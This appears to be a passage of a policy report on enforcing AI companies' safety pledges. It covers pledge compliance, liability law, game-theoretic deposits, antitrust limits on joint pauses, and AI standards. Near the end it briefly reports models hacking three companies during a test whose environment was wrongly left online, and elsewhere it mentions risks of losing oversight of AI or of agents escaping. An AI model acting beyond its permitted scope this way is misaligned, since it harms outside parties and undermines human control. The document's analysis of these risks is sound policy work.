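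The timetable makes some breaches easier to detect, since anyone can see whether a firm has named an auditor by a given date, but it adds no penalty for them. It also lets a firm hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. This would be an improvement, because a board can otherwise keep a bad report private.

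### How well firms kept earlier pledges

The 2023 commitments created no central record of compliance, so researchers had to collect the evidence themselves. In December 2024, for example, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office to ask what progress the company had made.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the company published no evidence the researchers could credit, though it might still have good security that it prefers not to describe. But undisclosed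 compliance does little to help a rival decide whether to trust the pledge.

High scores do not prove that the pledge worked either, because, as FedScoop notes, companies might have done the same things without it. When FedScoop asked the 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep to the commitments, only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published by then. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one. The study used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. The scores measure the written plans,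 not whether companies followed them, so they are an upper limit on what the Seoul pledge could achieve.

Even when a company appears to have broken a voluntary commitment, the breach can be hard to establish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and no institution had the authority to decide who was right.

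### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic went further than most by promising to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their dangers. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the firm would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

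Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It added that some safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, are beyond any company acting alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

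Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told the same magazine that he understood the change but saw it as a sign that methods of assessing risk were falling behind. He also worried that, without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

Anthropic is right that a lone pause may achieve little, as Gan's model also suggests, but the critics' point matters more for a race. Rivals had even less reason to rely on the promise once it was clear that Anthropic could rewrite it whenever keeping it became a burden. The firm did delay a training run later that year, so a company can hold back without having promised to. But its competitors could not plan around the delay, because they learned of it only when Anthropic announced it.

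OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. It allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every firm keeps such a clause, a release by the least careful firm can allow all the others to relax their requirements.

### When a broken promise breaks the law

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it need not prove that the firm intended to deceive. A case would be easier to bring against a company that advertised independent audits and never hired an auditor than against one accused of lacking "robust" controls, because the second company could dispute for years what "robust" means.

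The usual remedy for a first deception is weak. The FTC obtains an order, often for 20 years, that forbids the firm to repeat the deception, and in most cases it can seek civil penalties only if the firm violates the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's most common route to recovering consumers' money. Facebook paid nothing when it settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2012, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. In the deterrence formula, F was close to zero for the original breach and very large for the repeat. A large penalty for repeat violations may not deter a firm in a race, because the firm may need to cheat only once.

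Deception law also does not stop a firm from openly dropping a promise. If Anthropic had secretly ignored its promise to pause, the FTC might have had a case, but Anthropic announced the new policy, so customers knew what they were getting. The threat of a deception case can therefore force a firm to disclose that it is abandoning a promise, which at least informs its rivals, but cannot force it to keep the promise. Worse, the threat gives firms a reason to promise as little as possible and to word their promises too vaguely to be false.

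Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC is willing to act. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan told the agency to reconsider past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC has since cut back its cases about what AI products can do, but it still pursues false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. In autumn 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that he will compel documents and executives' testimony, which could expose broken promises even if no penalty follows. Ferguson also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to keep America ahead in AI (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)), and that role could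 conflict with his job at the FTC.

Shareholders can sue for damages if a company knowingly or recklessly makes a materially false statement about its safety practices and they lose money when the truth comes out. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can hold it liable for false statements in its registration document without proving intent. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over vague ambitions, but a false statement of fact, such as "we have hired an external auditor", can support a lawsuit.

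Shareholders can recover damages for a broken safety commitment only when the share price falls. A firm that secretly skips its safety checks and wins the race may see its shares rise, leaving its investors with no loss to claim. Investor suits are therefore much better at punishing breaches that end in scandal or disaster than those that benefit the firm.

The government can also write a safety promise into its purchase contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that bills the government while knowingly hiding its breach of an important condition can owe three times the government's loss. A whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share, so the Act raises both the penalty and the chance of detection. An agency can also stop buying from a company. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump directed agency heads to end contracts with companies whose repeated conduct conflicts with his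 administration's policies, according to Mondaq.

An agency can also use this power against a firm that keeps its safety limits. Tom's Hardware reported that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and that the firm's lawsuit was still unresolved in June. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other firms might conclude that keeping a safety promise can hurt them more than breaking it.

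### Promises that depend on rivals

A firm can avoid the risk of holding back alone by promising to comply only if its rivals do. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, both firms earn 4 if they comply and 2 if they race, while a lone defector earns 5 and its rival 0. Suppose the firms can sign a pledge that binds them only if both sign. A firm then never loses by signing, because it earns 4 instead of 2 if its rival also signs, and 2 either way if the rival doesn't.

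The condition removes the risk of going first, but each firm can still cheat if the pledge isn't enforced. To deter cheating, each firm can deposit a sum D with a neutral holder and forfeit it if an inspector catches it in a breach, which happens with probability q. A firm that expects its rival to comply earns 4 by complying and 5 − qD by cheating, so at q = 1/3 the deposit must exceed 3. A firm that expects its rival to cheat earns 0 by complying and 2 − qD by cheating too, so the deposit must exceed 6.

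The minimum deposit is smaller if the forfeited money goes to the other firm whenever the inspector catches only one of them. If the inspector's chances of catching each firm are independent, the minimum falls from 6 to 4.5, because a firm that complies while its rival does not may now be compensated. But each firm then profits when its rival is found guilty, which gives it a reason to make false accusations.

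When firms are in different countries, a deposit is easier to enforce than a fine because the holder already has the money and nobody has to ask a foreign court to collect it. The firms could also name an arbitrator to settle disputes. But they would have to make sure that competition law allows rivals to sign such a contract. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI firms' alleged coordination on pacing.

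Contract law sets another limit. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum for breach only if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and they refuse to enforce a penalty. In the example, a firm whose rival cheats loses 4, the difference between its payoff when both comply and its payoff when it complies alone. A court might accept a deposit of 4.5 as an estimate of that loss, but 6 is harder to defend. When cheating is less likely to be detected, the deposit needed to deter it rises further above the loss and looks more like a penalty. English courts have been more flexible since 2015. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, so the firms might do better to choose English law.

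### Firms that never signed

All these routes enforce a firm's own promises, so they cannot restrain a firm that has made none. DeepSeek did not sign the Accord and has no deposit to forfeit. US securities law generally covers only shares that trade on American exchanges or are bought or sold in the United States, while Zhipu and MiniMax list theirs in Hong Kong. Chinese developers also have no Pentagon contracts to lose.

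A conditional pledge has to specify how many firms must join before it takes effect. If it requires every serious competitor to join, one foreign holdout can keep it from taking effect. If it requires fewer, the signatories may lose ground to firms that stay outside. Wagman (2026) makes the same point about states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

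Signatories could reserve the right to speed up again if an outsider comes within, say, six months of them. This protects their lead, but it ends the restraint just when the race is closest. They would also need a reliable way to measure the outsider's progress, and a firm that wants to escape its promise has an incentive to exaggerate that progress.

Foreign competition does not yet make the Accord much harder to keep, because the signatories have promised audits but no delays, and an auditor's fee is trivial for companies of their size. A promise to wait 60 or 90 days before using a new model would be harder to keep, especially since The Decoder describes the Chinese models as not far behind and much cheaper.

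## Competition law and agreements between rival AI firms

A joint plan by AI firms to slow down is an agreement between competitors, and so is a pledge that binds each firm only if its rivals also sign. Courts and regulators that enforce competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, are suspicious of such agreements because sellers have long used them to raise prices and keep better products off the market. Fear of a cartel case may therefore keep a firm out of a pact that would make the race safer.

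### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se. The plaintiff then has to prove only that the rivals made the agreement, and the court will not consider their reasons for it.

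Restricting output is on that list because it tends to have the same effect as fixing prices. When all sellers produce less, buyers pay more. A joint slowdown limits how fast the product improves rather than how many units firms sell, but Holland & Knight warns that a court could still call it an output restriction because rivals would be agreeing to limit the quality or pace of production.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so Meta's decision to delay Muse did not breach it, and would not have even if rivals had independently chosen to wait too. Rivals may also lobby together for a law that restrains them all, a freedom the Supreme Court has recognised since 1961.

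Offers to rivals can be legally risky even if nobody accepts them. In 2010, the FTC brought a case against the truck-rental company U-Haul for inviting a competitor to raise prices. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). An offer to pause for safety is easier to defend than an invitation to raise prices, but the two are similar enough to concern a cautious lawyer.

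The Justice Department can bring criminal and civil cases under the Sherman Act. The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring civil ones. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss and collect the full amount from any one member of the conspiracy, which has no right to make the others contribute. If a joint delay cost business customers $2 billion, a single participant could owe $6 billion.

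The fear of such suits can prevent cooperation even if the firms would probably win. In the first section's assurance game, a firm complies if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above two-thirds. Suppose litigation costs each firm an expected amount L whenever the pact holds. Each firm then earns 4 − L from joint compliance, and the threshold rises to 2/(3 − L). The threshold is 80% at L = 0.5. At L = 1, a quarter of what joint compliance earns without litigation, it reaches 100%, so no amount of trust is enough.

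### Three agreements under the test

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google warn each other about accounts that seem to be copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American firms accuse Chinese labs of doing this on an industrial scale. The warnings might list network addresses and suspicious patterns of use, which reveal little about a firm's prices or plans. A court would apply the rule of reason and probably uphold the exchange. The legal risk rises if the firms' engineers also discuss the release dates or capabilities of their next models.

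Acting on the warnings together is harder, because a customer that the firms agree to cut off can call the agreement a group boycott, which is sometimes illegal per se. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

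The second agreement is a common release threshold. The firms promise not to release any model that completes more than a fifth of a shared set of hacking tasks until an outside evaluator has confirmed that the model's safeguards work. A plaintiff would call this an output restriction because it will delay some products, while the firms would call it a safety standard.

The Supreme Court limited that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society forbade its members to bid against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

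The firms would have to argue instead that their threshold makes competition work better. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, so a common test might help them choose and make them more willing to buy. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court took a similar argument for limits on dentists' advertising seriously because patients find it hard to judge the quality of dental care. But the main reason for a common rule is to prevent harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, and the defence is weaker for that purpose. It works best for dangers that customers care about, where the market already gives firms some reason to be careful.

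The threshold is also easier to defend if each firm remains free to be stricter, small developers can use the same evaluator at a reasonable price, and nobody exchanges release dates.

The third agreement is a six-month cap on the computing power each firm may use in a training run. Its only purpose is to restrain the firms, and it involves no joint testing or shared research. Felstead thinks a court might well hold such a pause illegal per se, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification could save an agreement that a court had classed that way.

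The firms might avoid the per se rule, since courts sometimes decline to apply it to arrangements they have little experience of, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. AI also differs from engineering services because a disaster could hurt millions of people who never bought the product. But a court that accepted both arguments would only move the case to the rule of reason, where the firms would still have to overcome the precedent set by *Professional Engineers*.

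The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement. If the developers sign a contract with each other, they risk per se condemnation.

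In a middle version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. Felstead finds this easier to defend but not safe, because one firm's failed test stops another firm's work. Courts have also treated separate contracts with a common partner as a single conspiracy when each firm signed knowing that its rivals would too.

According to Felstead, the main difficulty is that the features that make firms keep to a pause are also evidence that they agreed to it. In the repeated game, compliance depends on inspection and a penalty for cheating, and a contract that provides both is strong evidence for a plaintiff.

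### Existing ways to gain certainty

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on competitor collaborations that they had published in 2000. The guidelines contained two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally sue. One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and the other covered joint research where at least three independent rivals could do similar work. Neither applied to agreements that were illegal per se. A pact among all the leading AI firms would have fallen outside both zones, so those firms lost little protection when the guidelines were withdrawn, though they did lose some reassurance.

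The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. Felstead wants the agencies to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Several commenters, including RAND, asked for guidance on AI security. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering such guidance. For now, a firm that wants certainty has to use older tools.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies within 90 days of signing, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Firms could use the Act to build a shared testing laboratory. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products or what other research they do, so it would not protect the training cap and probably not the release threshold. The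 Act is also poorly suited to urgent warnings because, as Just Security observes, a researcher who wants to alert a rival to a new danger often has no formal contract to report to the agencies.

Firms can describe a specific plan, including a release threshold, to the Justice Department, which says in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. FTC advisory opinions work similarly. Both often take months, but early in the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised to answer health and safety requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

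A favourable letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. But courts may find the agencies' view persuasive, as Mondaq notes, so a letter is still useful in a private suit.

Firms that share threat information can point to the agencies' 2014 statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The statement covers technical information such as attack signatures and ways to defend against attacks. It doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

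Companies remained nervous about private suits even after the statement, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later. Under that law, firms do not violate antitrust law when they share certain threat information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. The law does not cover a warning that a model can help design a pathogen. Congress has extended it only to December 11, 2026, though the House's version of the annual defence bill would continue it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

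The strongest existing protection against antitrust claims is in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president mobilise industry for national defence. Under section 708, the government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement if conditions may directly threaten national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but section 708 is exempt.

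Section 708 could in principle cover even a training cap. But firms cannot start the process themselves, and Trump, who says that "whoever wins AI wins", might not want to start it. The process also takes time. The section 708 agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic took effect in August 2020, five months after the national emergency began.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's September essay asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers for some of the coordination he wants. He called this a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express. By October, the industry seemed to be asking for more. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

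OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. This contradicts Amodei less than it seems to, because Lehane was referring only to discussion. Rivals can discuss how to detect an escaped agent without agreeing on how quickly to train the next model.

Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption:

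- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He was giving his personal opinion.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law has room for safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said AI firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.
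- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products.

 

Smaller rivals objected too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Lawmakers have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

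As Ferguson says, his suspicion is strongest when the two requests come together. A pause that binds only the leaders helps smaller firms catch up, but if the leaders also obtain rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, those rules shield them from competition. Kanter's claim that firms can be safe without coordinating is harder to accept, because it assumes there is no race. A firm that tests its own model for another three months may lose the market in the meantime.

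None of the four officials said that a joint training cap would be lawful. Their assurances are most useful for sharing threat information, where the legal risk was already low. Officials also change their minds or leave. In 2019, the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the case months later without charges, but the companies had learned that agreeing to do more than the law requires can lead to an antitrust investigation.

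Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption and favours explicit safe harbours with conditions that exclude ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he did not expect such a statute soon. Three months later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

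Most of the antitrust experts who answered anonymously for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject an exemption but see value in agency guidance or review letters. One recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubts that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack the expertise and *Professional Engineers* may forbid it. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not say how many experts answered, so the replies are more useful as arguments than as a poll.

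### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress has a detailed proposal for a safe harbour. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026, with a matching bill in the House. The sponsors present it mainly as a defence against distillation by foreign adversaries, but it would also protect firms that jointly delay developing or releasing a model.

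The protection applies to six kinds of risk, according to a Just Security article by people who advised the sponsors on the bill. These risks include theft of models by China and three other countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers. All three of the agreements above could therefore qualify.

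A firm would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The department could ask a court to stop even a good-faith arrangement that was likely to increase the danger. Price fixing, market allocation and boycotts would stay illegal, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), which lists Google among the bill's supporters.

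These conditions address much of the worry about disguised cartels, but they leave firms with some risk. The protection is a defence, so a firm may have to be sued before it can use it. The "exclusively" requirement is demanding, since a joint pause would also save every participant a great deal of money on training. The bill would also only permit a pact, not enforce it, so a firm that signed one and then raced ahead would not be liable under the Act.

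Senators also tried to put an antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. They had secured a narrow one for AI companies earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The Senate's defence bill then stalled on July 14, when a vote to begin debate failed. At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the final text and the exemption had not become law. The AI provisions that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists as candidates for the final text concern chip exports. If the separate Banks–Schiff bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

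### How European law treats the same agreements

An American waiver would protect firms only from American law. If OpenAI and Google agreed in California to delay models that they sell in France, the European Commission could investigate, because the agreement would affect competition in the EU. The Commission could fine each firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and would probably be able to collect because both firms do business in Europe.

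Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a training cap almost exactly. If an agreement restricts competition "by object", meaning by its nature, the Commission need not prove harmful effects.

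That resembles the American per se rule, but the firms can still claim an exemption under Article 101(3). They must show that:

1. the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
3. every restriction is indispensable to achieving it; and
4. the agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

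A release threshold has a reasonable chance of being allowed under competition law. Safer models are an improvement that benefits users, and the firms would still compete on price and features. They would need evidence that no firm could apply the threshold alone and stay competitive. The cap is harder to defend, because it slows technical progress in the ordinary sense and suspends an important form of competition among all the leading firms at once.

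Another difficulty is that an agreement may benefit people outside the affected market. The Commission's 2023 guidelines accept some collective benefits from environmental agreements, but only where the consumers in that market substantially overlap with the people who benefit. AI firms could argue by analogy that their customers are among the people a catastrophe would harm. The Commission has not said it would accept this argument.

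A case about diesel cars shows how the European Commission treats agreements on technology. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Between 2009 and 2014 they and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans exhaust gas by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before based a cartel decision solely on a restriction of technical development.

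The carmakers had agreed to do less for public health, whereas a safety pact would commit AI firms to doing more. Competition law can help safety, since it would also forbid AI firms from agreeing not to outdo each other's safeguards. But the case gives little reason to think that a cap on training would be lawful. The Commission objected to rivals jointly holding back a technology they could have improved, which is what a training cap is meant to do.

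The decision also distinguished the cartel from lawful cooperation. The Commission did not object to a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks or to joint work on dosing software. AI firms might similarly share a test for dangerous capabilities while each remains free to build better safeguards than the others.

### Getting clearance in several countries

British law has a prohibition and an exemption much like those in Article 101, and the Competition and Markets Authority applies them separately from the European Commission. One agreement can therefore bring two sets of fines, as in April 2025, when both authorities fined carmakers over a cartel concerning the recycling of old vehicles. A British minister can also exclude an agreement from the prohibition for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as the government did in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies.

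China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology, and it applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. It allows exemptions for some purposes, including technical progress and the public interest. Its enforcement can be hard to separate from diplomacy. For example, the regulator announced an investigation of Google in February 2025 on the day new American tariffs took effect. A pact that slowed only American firms would probably suit the Chinese government, but one that included Chinese developers would need the regulator's consent.

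One country may even require conduct that another forbids. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices. The Chinese government told the court that it had required the companies to coordinate. The buyers won a judgment of about $147 million in 2013. In 2021, after the companies had faced 16 years of uncertainty about their liability, an appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for Chinese law.

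AI firms could reduce the risk of conflicting decisions on a pact by seeking parallel clearance. They would send the same text to every competition authority whose market matters and let the authorities share the firms' confidential evidence with one another. The pact would take effect only after each authority had approved it, as large mergers already do. It would need an end date and terms that satisfy the strictest authority. For example, if the European Commission insisted that European developers could join on equal terms, the text sent to American authorities would have to include that term too.

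Approval must also protect the firms from private suits. An American business review letter would not do this, but a section 708 agreement or a new statute could. In the EU, informal guidance does not bind national courts. A formal Commission decision that Article 101 does not apply would give firms much more certainty, but the Commission has made little or no use of that power. In Britain, a ministerial order could protect them from private suits.

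The pact would have to wait for the slowest authority to approve it. If four authorities each had an 80% chance of approving it within six months, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41%. Cooperation between the authorities would improve the odds, but even a six-month wait would be as long as the training cap itself.

Governments could avoid much of this by imposing the limit themselves. A firm that slows down because American law requires it to has not made an agreement with its rivals, so Article 101 would normally not apply. The firms would have to avoid agreeing on anything beyond what the law required, because competition law would apply to those additional terms.

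## Technical standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Competition law leaves AI firms fairly free to write one together, provided each firm may still exceed its requirements. Firms usually follow standards by choice, so a standard restrains a race only if it changes what firms earn or what they know about each other.

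### What a standard does in each game

In the first section's assurance game, each firm is willing to comply if its rival does, but the two may disagree about what complying means. Three months of safety testing could involve two engineers or a hundred. A standard that specifies the tests gives both firms and their customers the same definition of compliance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a clear definition doesn't change what firms do unless someone rewards compliance or penalizes violations.

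*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) distinguishes "network standards" from "enforced standards". Firms adopt network standards such as Wi-Fi without enforcement, because a device is more useful if it works with everyone else's. Enforced standards deal with harms to other people, such as pollution. Firms have a reason to break them, so these standards work only if some institution checks compliance and limits some benefit to firms that comply.

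This supports the claim about the prisoner's dilemma, but the claim about the assurance game needs a correction. Firms in an assurance game don't need a penalty, but they do need evidence about each other. A phone that ignores the network's protocol fails immediately and visibly, while an AI model released without safety tests looks like any other model.

Suppose Firm 1 initially puts the probability that Firm 2 complies at 1/2. An outside inspector always certifies a firm that complies, and certifies a firm that cheats with probability e. If Firm 2 produces a certificate, Firm 1's estimate rises to 1/(1 + e). Firm 1 needs an estimate above 2/3, so the certificate is enough only if e is below 1/2. If Firm 1's initial estimate is 1/3, e must be below 1/4.

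A certificate can also provide the reward needed to make firms comply in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the first section's table, a firm does better by complying, whatever its rival does, if the certificate's value to it, V, is more than 2. If half of the firms that cheat also obtain the certificate, V has to be more than 4, which is what a firm earns when both comply.

Cihon's best example of firms paying for such a reward is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. By 2017 there were more than 360,000 certificates across 171 countries, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per site. Firms paid because the certificate improved their standing with regulators. But these figures don't measure pollution, and Cihon admits that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. A frontier AI firm that waited 60 days before using a new model would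 give up far more than $100,000, so it would need a much larger reward.

The market also rewards a practice less the further it is from a sale. Cihon therefore thought a standard for safety in basic research was unlikely without a concerted effort by AI researchers, and found no precedent for one. The Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test, where this market incentive is weak. Standards can also speed up a race by making AI cheaper to deploy, which draws more money into research. Cihon responds that standards can spread safe practices and build trust between developers, but that only helps if somebody writes those standards, and companies have more reason to write the ones that help them sell.

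### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. In 2017, JTC 1 set up a subcommittee for AI, SC 42. Each participating country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. Google and Alibaba have no vote, but they can send experts to their national committees and to the working groups that write the drafts. A company that sends many experts can therefore gain influence over the standards despite having no vote.

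A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and several of them must commit to providing experts. A working group then writes and revises a draft, and the national bodies vote on it over 12 weeks. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text still needs technical changes, a final vote follows. The process usually takes about three years.

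Employers pay the salaries and travel costs of the experts who write ISO standards, national bodies pay subscriptions to ISO, and readers buy the finished standards, often for 100 to 200 Swiss francs each. A large company can easily afford to take part, but a start-up may have to send one of its few engineers to years of meetings.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC share an AI committee, JTC 21, which writes standards that the European Commission requests for the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies vote on them, and larger countries' votes weigh more. A draft normally goes through a public "Enquiry" and then a Formal Vote. The EU pays some of the costs and funds groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses, but these groups cannot vote. American companies can take part through their European subsidiaries.

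According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's management system, not individual models, and requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct its failures. An outside certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

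A certificate is good evidence that the firm had such a system and followed it in the parts of the business the certificate covers. It doesn't show that any model passed a test. Each firm decides how much risk to accept, so one might release a model that is good at hacking while another withholds a similar model, and both could be certified if each followed its own procedures. The standard also doesn't limit how fast a firm trains models.

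Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the firm disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A rival or customer who took the certificate as proof of safe testing would have been wrong. But the incident doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the standard or that its certifier made a mistake. An auditor would ask whether the firm had a procedure for supervising its partners and whether it fixed the fault afterwards.

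WunderGraph's *AI governance*, a software vendor's guide, points out that the certificate is not enough to comply with European law either. JTC 21 wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, to match the AI Act's requirements.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

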